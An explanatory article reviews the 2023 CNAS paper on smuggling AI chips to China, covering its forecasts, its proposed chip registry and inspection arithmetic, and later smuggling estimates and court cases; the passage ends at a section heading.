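# CNAS's 2023 paper "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" and how its warnings held up

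## What the October 2023 paper warned of

*Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* is a working paper that the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published on 24 October 2023. In it, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald argued that the smuggling of American AI chips into China, then perhaps a few hundred chips a year, could grow to thousands or tens of thousands, and they proposed four remedies to the US government. Fist, an engineer who had worked for an AI hardware company, was a fellow at CNAS. Grunewald, a former programmer, was a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). About three weeks earlier, IAPS had published a far longer report, *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023), which analyzed how such smuggling might work and how large it might become. Much of the CNAS paper summarizes that report.

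An AI chip is a processor built for training or running AI models. The most important ones in 2023 were data-centre graphics processing units (GPUs) designed by the American company Nvidia, namely the A100, released in 2020, which cost around $10,000, and the H100, released in 2022, which cost around $35,000. Buyers mostly want them already mounted in servers, eight to a machine. One such server weighs 123 kilograms, so smuggling usually means moving crates of heavy equipment. Quantity matters because the largest AI models need so many chips. Grunewald and Aird cite an estimate that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100s.

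### The rules and the agency that enforces them

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, announced restrictions on selling these chips to China on 7 October 2022. In its press release that day, *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), BIS argued that China used such chips to build advanced weapons, speed up military decisions and commit human rights abuses. From 21 October, exporters needed a licence to send China any chip that passed fixed thresholds for both computing power and interconnect, the speed at which a chip exchanges data with other chips. The rules also cover reexport, meaning shipment from one foreign country to another, so they still apply after a chip has legally left the United States.

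Because the rule covered only chips that met both thresholds, Nvidia could avoid it by slowing the interconnect without changing the rest of the chip. It sold the slowed chips in China as the A800 and H800, and by August 2023 Chinese technology companies had ordered $5 billion worth of Nvidia's permitted chips.

BIS closed that loophole on 17 October 2023, a week before the CNAS paper came out. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the new rule replaced the interconnect test with criteria based on a chip's total performance, its performance per unit of area, and whether its maker designed or marketed it for data centres. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its total performance score reached 4,800, or if it reached 1,600 and the chip's performance per unit of area was also high enough. BIS extended the licence requirement to 43 more countries, most of them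 in the Middle East, Africa and Central Asia, and for the first time applied it to companies headquartered in China, wherever they were buying. By CSET's reading, a French cloud company could probably still get a licence to send H100s to its Saudi subsidiary, while Alibaba's Saudi subsidiary would probably be refused.

Chinese companies could still legally rent controlled chips in someone else's data centre and use them over the internet. Grunewald and Aird leave this remote access out of their count because no chip crosses the Chinese border.

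Changing a threshold does little to stop people who ignore it. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a history of the controls from another Washington think tank, lists smuggling as a gap in the 2022 rules separate from the legal workarounds. BIS can investigate smugglers, fine them, prosecute them with the Justice Department, and blacklist companies to cut them off from American goods. It also makes end-use checks, in which an official confirms, before or after shipment, that a buyer is genuine and the goods are where they should be.

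The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which enforces US export controls, is small. Grunewald and Aird counted about 550 staff, some 240 of them in enforcement, and a 2023 budget below that of the National Endowment for the Arts. Nine export control officers worked abroad, and the one in Singapore also covered Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Thailand and Vietnam. In 2021 BIS made about 1,000 end-use checks worldwide for all controlled goods. It could take years to expose a shell company that its owners could replace in days. Grunewald and Aird knew of no US enforcement effort aimed specifically at AI chips, though they thought it about 70 percent likely that BIS would at least suspect large-scale smuggling within a year of it exceeding 25,000 chips annually.

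### The market in 2023

Evidence of smuggling was thin. Reuters had found Chinese vendors who could supply A100s in small numbers, at about $19,000 apiece, and a video on the Chinese site Bilibili showed someone testing four H100s. The video is the better evidence because nobody ever sold H100s legally in China. Chinese customers could buy A100s legally until the autumn of 2022, so the ones on sale may have been old stock. *Chinese Firms Are Evading Chip Controls*, a 2023 Foreign Policy commentary that Fist co-wrote, mentioned reports of 40,000 to 50,000 restricted chips already in China, but Grunewald and Aird thought that most of these had arrived before the ban.

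Fist and Grunewald's best guess in the CNAS paper was that hundreds of controlled chips, and plausibly the low thousands, would reach China illegally in 2023. Grunewald and Aird's IAPS report gave a range of 25 to 5,000. Independent entrepreneurs seemed to be running the trade, more than sophisticated state-backed networks. Grunewald and Aird suspected that a shortage of A800s and H800s explained most of the smuggling, and wrote that with enough of them available, there would be almost no smuggling of the better chips. They wrote this before 17 October, and once BIS required licences for the A800 and H800 as well, their reasoning implied a stronger motive to smuggle.

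"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" gives three reasons for expecting a larger and better organised trade. First, demand would rise, because more powerful AI would matter more to the Chinese state, its companies and its armed forces, and the most capable systems take the most computing. Second, the chips Chinese buyers could get legally would fall further behind those available to everyone else, because the American threshold stood still while performance per dollar doubled roughly every two years, and Chinese chipmakers looked unlikely to make up the difference. Third, there would be more controlled chips to divert, in a market that analysts expected to grow by about 30 percent a year. There was also a precedent, as sellers in Hong Kong and mainland China shipped about $570 million worth of American chips to Russia in 2022 alone, despite sanctions.

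Grunewald and Aird also mention factors that might limit smuggling: the option of renting chips, a weak Chinese economy, and the diplomatic embarrassment if a state-sponsored operation came to light. They did not expect cost to deter anyone. They estimated that smuggling might add $4,700 to the price of a chip if smugglers bought in small lots and about $580 if they bought in bulk, assuming they charged just enough to cover expenses.

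"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" argues that the United States could tolerate the smuggling of tens or hundreds of chips a year. Training a leading general-purpose model takes thousands or tens of thousands of chips, and China would have to equip several labs on that scale to keep pace, so a few hundred smuggled chips a year would leave it far short. Even if more got through, enforcement would raise their price. By this standard, smuggling in 2023 was still more or less tolerable, according to the paper's best guess.

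But the standard works only for large models. In *Comments on the Advanced Computing/Supercomputing IFR* (2024), a submission to BIS on the October 2023 rule, CNAS experts noted that models built for a single job, such as predicting protein sequences or steering a robot, take only tens to hundreds of controlled chips to train. Even if smuggling were kept low enough to hold back large models, it could still supply enough chips to train a few of these single-purpose ones.

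### How the forecast worked

Grunewald and Aird forecast how many chips smugglers could obtain if people linked to the Chinese state, or acting with its tacit approval, set out to smuggle on a large scale. They placed the attempt in 2025, when they expected the worldwide chip shortage to have eased. They assumed BIS would have roughly the resources it had in 2023 and nobody would introduce new measures against chip smuggling in the meantime.

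"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" identifies the two routes that could carry the most chips, both through third countries. In the first, many shell companies, which exist only on paper, each buy a small number of chips from one of Nvidia's resellers. In the second, smugglers set up a few real cloud companies as fronts. Each front rents computing power to genuine customers, which gives it a reason to order in bulk from Nvidia or a server maker, and then sends most of the chips to China. Fronts cost more to set up than shell companies and face closer vetting, but each can move far more chips.

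Nobody knew the quantities that either route depends on, so "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" gave each one a range and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, a computer picks a random value from each range, calculates how many chips would get through with those values, and repeats the process many times. The results show which totals are common and which occur only when every value favors the smugglers.

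Grunewald and Aird assumed that the cloud route would involve about two fronts at a time (range 0.4 to 14), each buying 8,000 chips a year (1,000 to 60,000) and diverting 80 percent of them, with 2 percent of those lost on the way. Multiplying the middle values gives 12,544 chips a year (2 × 8,000 × 0.8 × 0.98). The simulation, which drew on the full ranges, had a middle result of 14,000.

The estimate for the shell-company route is rough and uses more inputs. It starts from the 21 distributors that Nvidia listed in the relevant countries and allows for 1.7 times as many by 2025. It assumes each has a 60 percent chance of selling to a shell company at any given time, a figure the authors call a conjecture. Three shell companies per distributor buy 100 chips a year each, and again 2 percent go missing. Multiplying these values gives about 6,300 chips, but the simulation's middle result was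 only 1,500, presumably because the code lets some of the inputs fall much closer to zero than their averages suggest.

| Estimate for 2025 | Middle result | 95 percent range | Chance of more than 25,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell companies buying small lots | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 | 13 percent |
| Cloud companies as fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 | 33 percent |
| Overall judgement | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 | about 20 percent |

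The overall judgement in the last row also allows for other chipmakers, for strategies Grunewald and Aird had not modelled, and for their general sense that large-scale smuggling is "harder in practice than it seems from afar", so it is not the sum of the two routes. They counted smuggling as large once it reached 25,000 chips a year. They admit this threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they thought that many chips a year should sustain at least one Chinese AI lab for the next five years or so.

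Fist and Grunewald give rougher figures in the CNAS paper. They estimate that smugglers could obtain thousands to tens of thousands of chips a year if they aimed to, and their simulated totals range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands under various plausible assumptions. As a check, they calculate that the upper bound would equal about 4 percent of all the AI chips produced worldwide in 2025. That wording is a little loose, because the underlying calculation in the IAPS report divides 200,000 smuggled chips by the 5 million that Nvidia alone might make of its two latest generations. The comparison still shows that an outcome hundreds of times above the tolerable level would take only one chip in every 25.

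The IAPS inputs also predate the rule of 17 October. They assume that Nvidia could ship to all the third countries considered without a licence, but the rule required one for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The effect on the totals was probably modest. Grunewald and Aird had heard that restrictions on Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were coming, and guessed that these would reduce smuggling through shell companies by about a tenth.

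*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, the 2025 follow-up by Grunewald and Fist, restates the 2023 forecast more precisely as a 50 percent chance of more than 12,500 smuggled chips in 2024, given a concerted effort. It estimates that smugglers brought in around 140,000 chips that year. The 12,500 figure is more than double the IAPS report's middle figure for 2025, so the two sets of numbers are not interchangeable, although both fit within "thousands to tens of thousands".

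Grunewald and Aird say their assumptions produce more smuggling than they expected to see, and the CNAS paper presents its estimates mainly as a sign that large-scale smuggling was "at least plausible". The forecast is difficult to prove wrong because it depends on a serious smuggling effort and its range is so wide. Little smuggling in 2024 might only have meant that nobody tried very hard, and a range from 150 to 200,000 would include almost any result. The firmer claim is that BIS, as it stood in 2023, would probably not be able to limit smuggling to a few hundred chips a year if a serious effort did come.

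## What the paper proposed, and the arithmetic behind it

Fist and Grunewald listed as wide a range of countermeasures as they could, ranked them, and then asked export control experts in government and industry to help narrow the list. They favored measures that would not require much more government work as the number of chips grew, needed no new money from Congress, and acted at the point of sale, where a few large firms dominate. They also wanted measures that would work wherever a chip was headed, because Russia or a terrorist group might want AI chips too.

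A private memo set out six measures, which Grunewald and Aird summarize in the IAPS report. They had high confidence in only two, a chip registry and a larger budget for BIS. They guessed that all six together would cut the chance of smugglers obtaining more than 25,000 chips in 2025 from one in five to one in twenty or less. The CNAS paper has four recommendations. It omits the proposed interagency program to protect the AI supply chain and combines stricter customer checks and new licences into one recommendation.

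### The four recommendations

BIS did not know where exported chips were supposed to be, so it could not tell whether any were missing. Fist and Grunewald's first recommendation was therefore a chip registry, a central record of who owns each exported controlled chip, and a program to inspect randomly selected chips from it. Exporters would supply the data under a licence with a presumption of approval, which BIS grants unless it has a reason to refuse. Grunewald and Aird suggested recording each chip's serial number, model, user and the building that houses it. They expected the reporting to require about one full-time employee per exporting company.

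The second recommendation is a licence or reporting requirement for high-volume exports, aimed at cloud companies that act as fronts. Approval would again be the default, but sellers would have to screen their customers. The seller might have to visit the customer's premises, have staff in the United States approve the sale, and write into the contract that the customer needs a BIS licence before reselling any chips. To save work, BIS could review each customer once and then let it buy any number of chips.

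The rule might not do much against a well-run front company. Grunewald and Aird thought inspectors might find nothing wrong at one, because it serves real customers. If BIS reviewed the company only once, it could keep buying chips after it passed. Smaller buyers might escape the rule altogether, because Grunewald and Aird suggested applying it to orders of more than 100 or more than 1,000 chips, and the typical shell company in their forecast buys 100 a year.

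Third, the United States would encourage other governments to run their own end-user verification programs, with BIS helping to train their officers. The CNAS paper names India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore, Taiwan, Thailand, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. The United States could offer the inducement as part of a trade agreement, but Grunewald and Aird warn that such agreements can take years to negotiate.

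The last recommendation is that Congress give BIS about $57 million more a year from fiscal year 2025, an increase of roughly 30 percent over its 2023 budget of $191 million. About $45 million would pay for modernizing enforcement along lines that CSIS proposed in 2022, and the rest would pay for the registry and inspections. The request breaks the paper's own rule against measures that need new money from Congress, although BIS could try out the registry on its existing budget. "Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" concedes that the request might be politically difficult, but says BIS would probably need the money anyway as the number of exported chips grew.

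### How the inspections would work

The earlier *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (April 2023) describes a version of random chip inspection that it credits to a researcher named Shavit. Inspectors pick a random sample of the chip IDs that a data centre has declared, and the operator has to show them those chips. In Fist and Grunewald's cheaper variant, the chips are sent to the inspectors.

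Every two weeks BIS would draw a set of IDs from the registry and notify the owners. Each owner would have to mail the chip to one of 30 offices of the US Commercial Service, the Commerce Department's trade promotion arm abroad. The deadline would be too short for anyone to bring a chip back from China unnoticed. Staff would compare the ID with the registry, look for signs of tampering, and use the package receipt to check that the chip had come from the right place. They would return it within a day or two. BIS could also send someone to inspect the chip on site, which the CNAS paper calls the "gold standard".

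If an owner failed to produce a chip, or the chip failed inspection, BIS could investigate that owner and any previous ones, or check the owner's premises. A single missing chip could therefore lead BIS to a whole missing shipment. BIS could also issue a temporary denial order to stop the owner from buying more chips.

The inspections would mean pulling working chips out of data centres, which already replace faulty ones routinely. Nvidia's specifications imply that a little under 1 percent of A100s fail each year. On Titan, an American supercomputer, GPUs had failed about five times as fast as their specification implied, so Fist and Grunewald put the real rate for A100s at about 5 percent. At that rate, 100 of every 2,000 chips would fail each year, and the inspections would remove one more. Even on Nvidia's most optimistic figure, 13 of the 2,000 would fail.

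### How many chips to inspect

BIS would not need to find every smuggled chip, only enough to learn that large-scale smuggling was going on. Suppose that *S* chips are in the registry and *N* of them are missing. A chip drawn at random is missing with probability *N/S*, and is where it should be with probability 1 − *N/S*. If BIS draws *n* chips, the chance that all of them are in place is (1 − *N/S*) multiplied by itself *n* times. To have a probability *p* of finding at least one missing chip, BIS needs that chance to fall to 1 − *p*:

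(1 − *N/S*)^*n* = 1 − *p*

Taking logarithms of both sides gives the number of inspections:

*n* = ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N/S*)

Fist and Grunewald estimated that about 1 million controlled chips were already abroad, and they wanted a 90 percent chance of noticing if 10,000 had disappeared. The missing share, *N/S*, is therefore 0.01, and the number of inspections needed, *n*, is ln(0.1) / ln(0.99), or about 229. Repeating this every six months takes about 460 inspections a year, which they round to 500, or one for every 2,000 chips. With 10 million chips abroad and 10,000 missing, BIS would need ten times as many inspections, because each one would be a tenth as likely to select a missing chip.

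The CNAS paper describes this as 90 percent confidence that large-scale smuggling has not occurred. Strictly, the formula gives the chance of finding a missing chip if 10,000 are gone. After six months of clean inspections, the probability that smugglers have taken 10,000 chips also depends on how likely that seemed beforehand.

The calculation also assumes that all 10,000 chips are missing for the whole six months. If they disappeared at a steady rate instead, the chance of detecting a missing chip by the end of that period would be about 68 percent. The assumption matters less over time because smuggled chips stay missing and BIS would keep selecting chips to inspect. Once all 10,000 were gone, another full year of inspections would have a 99 percent chance of detecting at least one missing chip.

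### What it would cost

A pilot could cost less than $1 million. BIS would pay to set up the registry and would use some of its existing end-use checks to look for randomly selected chips.

The full program would cost about $11 million a year, nearly all of it for staff. Fist and Grunewald budget for three people at a central office and one at each of the 30 regional offices, at $300,000 each including overheads, which makes $9.9 million. Cameras and ID scanners add $120,000 a year. A reserve of 100 chips, to lend to owners while BIS has theirs, adds $800,000. On top of these fixed costs, each inspection would cost about $200. The items they list for an inspection come to $150, and the remaining $50 is presumably for mailing the chip back.

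With 500 inspections a year the total is $10.9 million, and with 5,000 it is $11.8 million. At 500, each inspection would cost about $22,000, more than twice the price of an A100, because each regional office would inspect only about 17 chips a year. Fist and Grunewald were budgeting for growth, and thought the 30 offices' combined capacity of 30,000 inspections a year would be enough for 70 million exported chips. Their formula gives about 32,000 inspections for that many chips, slightly more than the offices could handle. Running the offices at full capacity would cost nearly $17 million, which is above their quoted range of $10 million to $12 million.

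### Too few inspections to notice a few hundred chips

Fist and Grunewald wanted to limit smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year, but they designed the inspections to detect a loss of 10,000 chips. The same formula shows how much harder smaller losses are to detect.

| Chips missing | Chance that 229 inspections find at least one, with 1 million exported | Inspections needed a year, with 1 million exported | Inspections needed a year, with 10 million exported |
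|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 90 percent | 460 | 4,600 |
| 1,000 | 20 percent | 4,600 | 46,000 |
| 100 | 2 percent | 46,000 | 460,000 |

To have a 90 percent chance of noticing 100 missing chips in a million, BIS would have to inspect about 23,000 every six months, or 46,000 a year. That is 50 percent more than the full program could handle, and it would cost at least $20 million a year, not counting extra staff. This is a modest sum for a government, but the cost would rise as more chips went abroad. With 10 million chips abroad, having the same chance of noticing 100 missing ones would take 460,000 inspections a year. At $200 each, they would cost almost half of BIS's 2023 budget.

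So the scheme could reveal an operation big enough to supply a large AI lab, but smugglers could go well past the tolerable level before BIS was likely to notice. It would also work better against cloud fronts than shell companies. If BIS inspects one chip in 2,000 each year, a front that has diverted 6,400 chips has about a 96 percent chance of being caught within a year. For a shell company that has diverted 100, the chance is about 5 percent, and its owners could replace it long before it was likely to be caught.

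"Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China" suggests that BIS could do better by inspecting more of the chips that went to risky buyers and fewer of those that went to trusted cloud companies. If all 100 missing chips were among the riskiest 100,000 of a million chips, BIS could reach the same 90 percent with about 4,600 inspections a year, well within the program's capacity. But this depends on BIS knowing which buyers are risky, and a well-disguised front company looks like a safe buyer. The paper also suggests exempting purchases of eight or fewer chips while that part of the market remains small, which would leave the smallest sales outside the program.

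### What the formula takes for granted

BIS can only select chips for inspection from the registry. Grunewald and Aird point out that a chip bought in the United States and shipped straight to China would never enter a registry of exports. They thought smugglers were unlikely to favor this route, because American customs officers and chipmakers would be more likely to catch them. BIS could close the gap by making sellers report domestic sales too, but Grunewald and Aird were unsure whether it had the authority. Under the reporting rule they describe, a chip enters the registry when someone exports it or passes it on, so the million or so chips already abroad would stay out unless their owners passed them on or BIS asked about them separately. If half of the 10,000 smuggled chips were unregistered, the chance of detecting the smuggling with 229 inspections would drop from 90 percent to 68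 percent.

The registry also has to stay accurate as chips change hands. Grunewald and Aird expected some resellers to leave sales unreported or give false information, and they thought random inspections would remedy this. An owner who sells a chip without reporting the sale will have nothing to send if BIS selects that chip for inspection, so owners have a reason to report. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), which takes up the mail-in idea as "random return requests", adds that BIS could compare companies' reports for inconsistencies.

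That helps less with chips that owners report as lost or destroyed. At the 5 percent failure rate that Fist and Grunewald assume, about 50,000 of a million chips would break down each year, five times the number of missing chips they hoped to detect. They propose that owners report destroyed chips to the registry but do not explain how BIS would confirm that a chip had been destroyed.

Finally, inspectors must be able to trust what they see. The mail-in scheme relies entirely on the ID and the tamper check, for which Fist and Grunewald allow less than ten minutes a chip. In 2025 they wrote that smugglers could easily fool manual inspections. They described a case, first reported by The Information, in which a broker rented space in a Malaysian data centre to house about 2,400 H100s in case Nvidia staff came to inspect them. Some weeks later the chips went on to China. Random draws would have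 an advantage over a single visit here, because BIS could ask for one of the chips at any time after they had left. But at one chip in 2,000 a year, it would ask for only one or two of the 2,400.

### Location verification

A chip could also help to show where it is, for example by sending signals, so that verification doesn't depend on its owner producing it. This form of location verification is not among the CNAS paper's four recommendations, but Grunewald and Aird mention it in the IAPS report. In a footnote, they describe chips that would regularly report their location and use to a central authority, and call this a "more severe alternative" to making companies report. When discussing the limits of their work, they add that if developers could one day build dangerous models with only a few chips, it might become necessary to track every AI chip closely, perhaps with features built into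 the hardware. They saw a registry as a fairly light first step toward that.

CNAS followed with comments to BIS in February 2024. Their introduction highlights two ways to tackle diversion: a registry with random inspections, and new country groups based on the risk that chips sent there will end up elsewhere. It does not highlight location verification, even though it calls preventing China from getting the few chips that single-purpose models need "a highly difficult problem for enforcement". Grunewald and Aird had suggested on-chip tracking for much the same problem, and random inspections work least well when so few chips are missing.

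## What is known of smuggling from 2024 to 2026

Large-scale smuggling seems to have begun within months of the CNAS paper. In written testimony to the House science committee in 2025, Gregory Allen of CSIS said there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023. But people in the industry had told him that large H100 smuggling operations were under way by early 2024. Between those dates, BIS had cut off China's legal supply of A800s and H800s.

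Three news outlets reported on the trade that summer. The New York Times reported an order worth $103 million. The Information traced the 2,400 H100s that passed through a Malaysian data centre. That order was worth $120 million, or $50,000 per chip including servers. According to Allen, The Information spoke to people from eight smuggling networks, each of which gave evidence of deals worth more than $100 million. The Wall Street Journal found about 70 sellers advertising controlled chips and verified 25 of them.

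People who sell smuggled chips may exaggerate how many they can get, so prices are stronger evidence than their claims. The press reports suggest that smuggled chips cost little more in China than legal ones did in the United States, and that they arrived within weeks. If few chips were getting through, buyers would presumably have had to pay far more and wait longer.

### The June 2025 estimate

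Grunewald and Fist used these reports to estimate that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The median is roughly eleven times the 12,500 they had forecast in 2023. At the median, smuggled chips would make up about 10 percent of the AI training compute that China acquired in 2024, but the estimates range from 1 to 40 percent.

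Besides the reports, which came from six news outlets, they used online listings from two Chinese shopping sites and a forum, 57 for servers and 75 for individual chips. Among listings that gave the seller's stock, the average was about 1,200 chips for servers and 400 for individual chips. Applying those averages to all 132 listings gives 98,400 chips, which they round to 100,000. They call the data "patchy and likely unreliable", and suspect that some of the listings are fake. Several sellers could also be advertising the same chips, but the largest deals probably never appear on a public website.

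The estimate comes from another Monte Carlo simulation, described in their Appendix A. It covers the same two routes as the 2023 forecast, shell companies and cloud fronts, but measures the shell-company route by counting the vendors who sell the chips in China.

| Input for 2024 | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Vendors selling controlled chips in China | 38 | 150 |
| Chips each vendor sells per month | 17 | 1,000 |
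| Cloud companies acting as fronts | 1 | 10 |
| Chips each front buys per year | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Share of its chips that a front diverts | 40 percent | 99 percent |

In 2023, the cloud fronts accounted for the larger total. By 2025, nearly all the press reports were about shell companies, so Grunewald and Fist gave a 75 percent chance that only the shell-company route mattered in 2024, a 20 percent chance that both routes did, and a 5 percent chance that the whole framework was wrong.

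The result depends mostly on how much a typical vendor sells. With ranges this wide, the natural midpoint is the geometric mean, which is about 75 vendors selling 130 chips a month each. Together they would sell 117,000 chips a year (75 × 130 × 12), not far from the published median. But Grunewald and Fist also write that the average in the news reports was about 200 chips per vendor per *year*, or 17 a month, which is the bottom of their range. At that rate, 75 vendors would sell only 15,000 chips a year, and the 2023 forecast would look almost exactly right.

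They chose a higher estimate because reporters had found single deals of 2,000, 2,400 and 4,800 chips, and because the most professional smugglers may have gone undetected. They also conceded that reporters are more likely to hear about large orders than small ones, which would lower the estimate. So most of the elevenfold increase comes from a judgement about sales that nobody had observed.

The paper expresses different levels of confidence in different places. In one, it says the evidence "strongly suggests" that at least 100,000 chips were smuggled, although its own model allows for 10,000. Elsewhere it describes a total above 100,000 as more likely than not, which fits the model much better. If the two vendor ranges follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, there is about a 55 percent chance that the shell-company route alone passed 100,000 chips.

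### Other estimates

The main independent estimate, *Diversion and resale* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI, puts the total smuggled into China through the end of 2025 at a median of 660,000 "H100-equivalents", with a 90 percent confidence range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one. At the median, smuggling would have supplied about a third of China's AI computing power.

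These figures can't be compared directly with Grunewald and Fist's, which count chips and cover a single year. The two estimates also draw on some of the same kinds of press reports, so they are not fully independent. But Epoch AI also used indictments, and it separates the smuggling it has evidence for from the smuggling it infers. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips, and the rest of the median estimate is an allowance for undetected smuggling. The 300,000 includes allegations that no court has tested. Still, it makes a total as low as 10,000 chips in 2024 hard to believe, unless nearly all the smuggling happened in 2025.

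Trade statistics offer a check that doesn't rely on smugglers' accounts. In September 2026, Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian records of the same trade (listed under *Geopolitics of AI*). China reported importing $3.8 billion worth of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia reported exporting only $0.6 billion worth to China. Smuggling could explain the gap, because smugglers have a strong reason to disguise servers leaving Malaysia but less reason to disguise them on arrival in China, where American export rules don't apply. At $50,000 a chip, the $3.2 billion difference would equal about 64,000 chips through Malaysia alone. However, countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, and Epoch AI says only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling.

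A letter from Senator Cotton's office (2025) to the Commerce Secretary cites a Financial Times report estimating that sellers moved about $1 billion worth of controlled chips into China in three months of 2025. By the same rough conversion, that is 20,000 chips.

### The court cases

Prosecutors have to prove particular shipments, so their cases are firmer evidence than any of these estimates, but they cover far less of the trade. The Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026) said in a joint statement on 16 November 2026 that 17 people had been charged in six investigations under the Trump administration, over chips worth billions of dollars. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) covers 14 defendants in five cases and reports guilty pleas, judgments and one ruling that excluded key evidence.

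The largest case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026 federal prosecutors indicted three people over $2.5 billion worth of servers: Wally Liaw, a co-founder of Super Micro; Steven Chang, formerly general manager of its Taiwanese arm; and Willy Sun, a Taiwanese broker. The indictment alleges that some of the equipment went on to China in unmarked boxes, so $2.5 billion should probably be treated as an upper limit on the value of what arrived there.

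An inspection in August 2025 gives a better idea of the amount. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers at the buyer's site, but prosecutors allege that the inspectors saw nonworking dummies and that the real servers had already gone to China. If all 2,107 were dummies and each real server held eight chips, almost 17,000 chips had gone. That is more than the 2023 forecast for all smugglers combined in 2024.

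Prosecutors also describe preparations for a Commerce Department visit that December. According to the indictment, a recording from the night before shows Sun and others swapping serial-number stickers. Sun then allegedly answered the inspectors' questions while posing as an assistant at the buyer's law firm. Smugglers had reportedly used a similar trick before. Allen's testimony quotes a December 2024 report in The Information that smugglers were copying the serial numbers of servers already in China and attaching them to other machines.

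The case has produced one conviction so far. Under an agreement dated 12 November 2026, Sun pleaded guilty to four counts and promised to testify if prosecutors ask. The court is due to sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027, and Chang, who lives in Taiwan, remains at large. Prosecutors' claims about the two Super Micro men therefore remain allegations. Neither Super Micro nor Nvidia is a defendant.

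The alleged scheme resembles the cloud route in its size and in having a single buyer order in bulk from a server maker. But in the 2023 forecast, the smugglers had to deceive the seller, whereas here prosecutors accuse one of the seller's founders.

Two cases in Asia look more like smuggling through shell companies. In early 2025, Singapore charged three people with fraud for allegedly misrepresenting the final destination of $390 million worth of servers. At $50,000 per chip, that is about 7,800 chips, which matches the 2023 forecast for one cloud front company's annual purchases. In August 2026, Taiwanese prosecutors indicted nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 servers containing the newer B300 chip. They alleged that 74 of the servers had entered China.

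Three of the American cases also involve front buyers or false paperwork. They follow a route that Grunewald and Aird had thought unlikely, in which smugglers buy chips in the United States and ship them from there. Prosecutors in Los Angeles describe shipments sent abroad with valid-looking papers for Malaysia or Singapore. Prosecutors in Houston describe an American warehouse where Nvidia's markings were replaced with those of a made-up brand. Prosecutors in Tampa allege that the buyer was a real-estate company that had completed no property deals.

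These cases may reflect where American investigators can work more than where most smuggling happens. Grunewald and Fist note that BIS acts most effectively against people with a presence in the United States.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips in bulk, is the suspected company most like the cloud front that the CNAS paper described, although nobody has proved that it smuggled anything. In a letter summarizing a New York Times investigation, Senator Cotton described it as a spin-off of 7Road, a Chinese government-owned cloud company. According to the letter, Megaspeed bought billions of dollars' worth of chips and had nearly empty offices in Malaysia and Singapore. American officials found controlled chips still in their boxes at a Malaysian data centre.

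Two billion dollars would buy about 40,000 chips at $50,000 each, five times what the 2023 forecast assumed for a typical front company. Unopened boxes are odd for a business that rents out chips, but the data centre may not have been ready. A real cloud company could also legally serve Chinese customers remotely, as long as the chips stayed in Southeast Asia.

The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024, according to its joint statement with the Justice Department. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The same month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments promise action over any crime that "may have occurred" but announce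 no charges.

On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department moved to blacklist Megaspeed and six other entities, which means they need a licence to buy American technology. The filing, as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026), cites a "significant risk" that they are or will become involved in diversion, which is a lower standard than finding that they diverted chips.

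Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to the Singaporean broadcaster CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026). If outsiders can check the census, it would help settle whether Megaspeed smuggled chips, because a company that still has all its chips cannot have smuggled any. The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that Singapore's police had found no offence by mid-November, but inquiries there continue.

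### What Nvidia says

Nvidia long disputed that much smuggling was taking place. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any diversion of AI chips. The company has also said it insists that its partners "strictly adhere to all export control restrictions", and that illicit trade would be "a burden on our business, not a benefit". The claim about its business has some merit, because widespread smuggling could lead the US government to restrict sales to more countries.

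Huang has since changed his position on whether smuggling is happening. He resigned on 12 November 2026 and returned to the job eleven days later. On 3 December, he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

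Both statements could be true, because Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, whose machines may pass through several resellers before they reach a user. Grunewald and Fist argue that the law gives companies an incentive not to look too closely, since an exporter commits a crime only if it breaks the rules willfully. Nvidia could therefore have met its legal duties while a great many of its chips went to China.

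### Legal sales and the motive to smuggle

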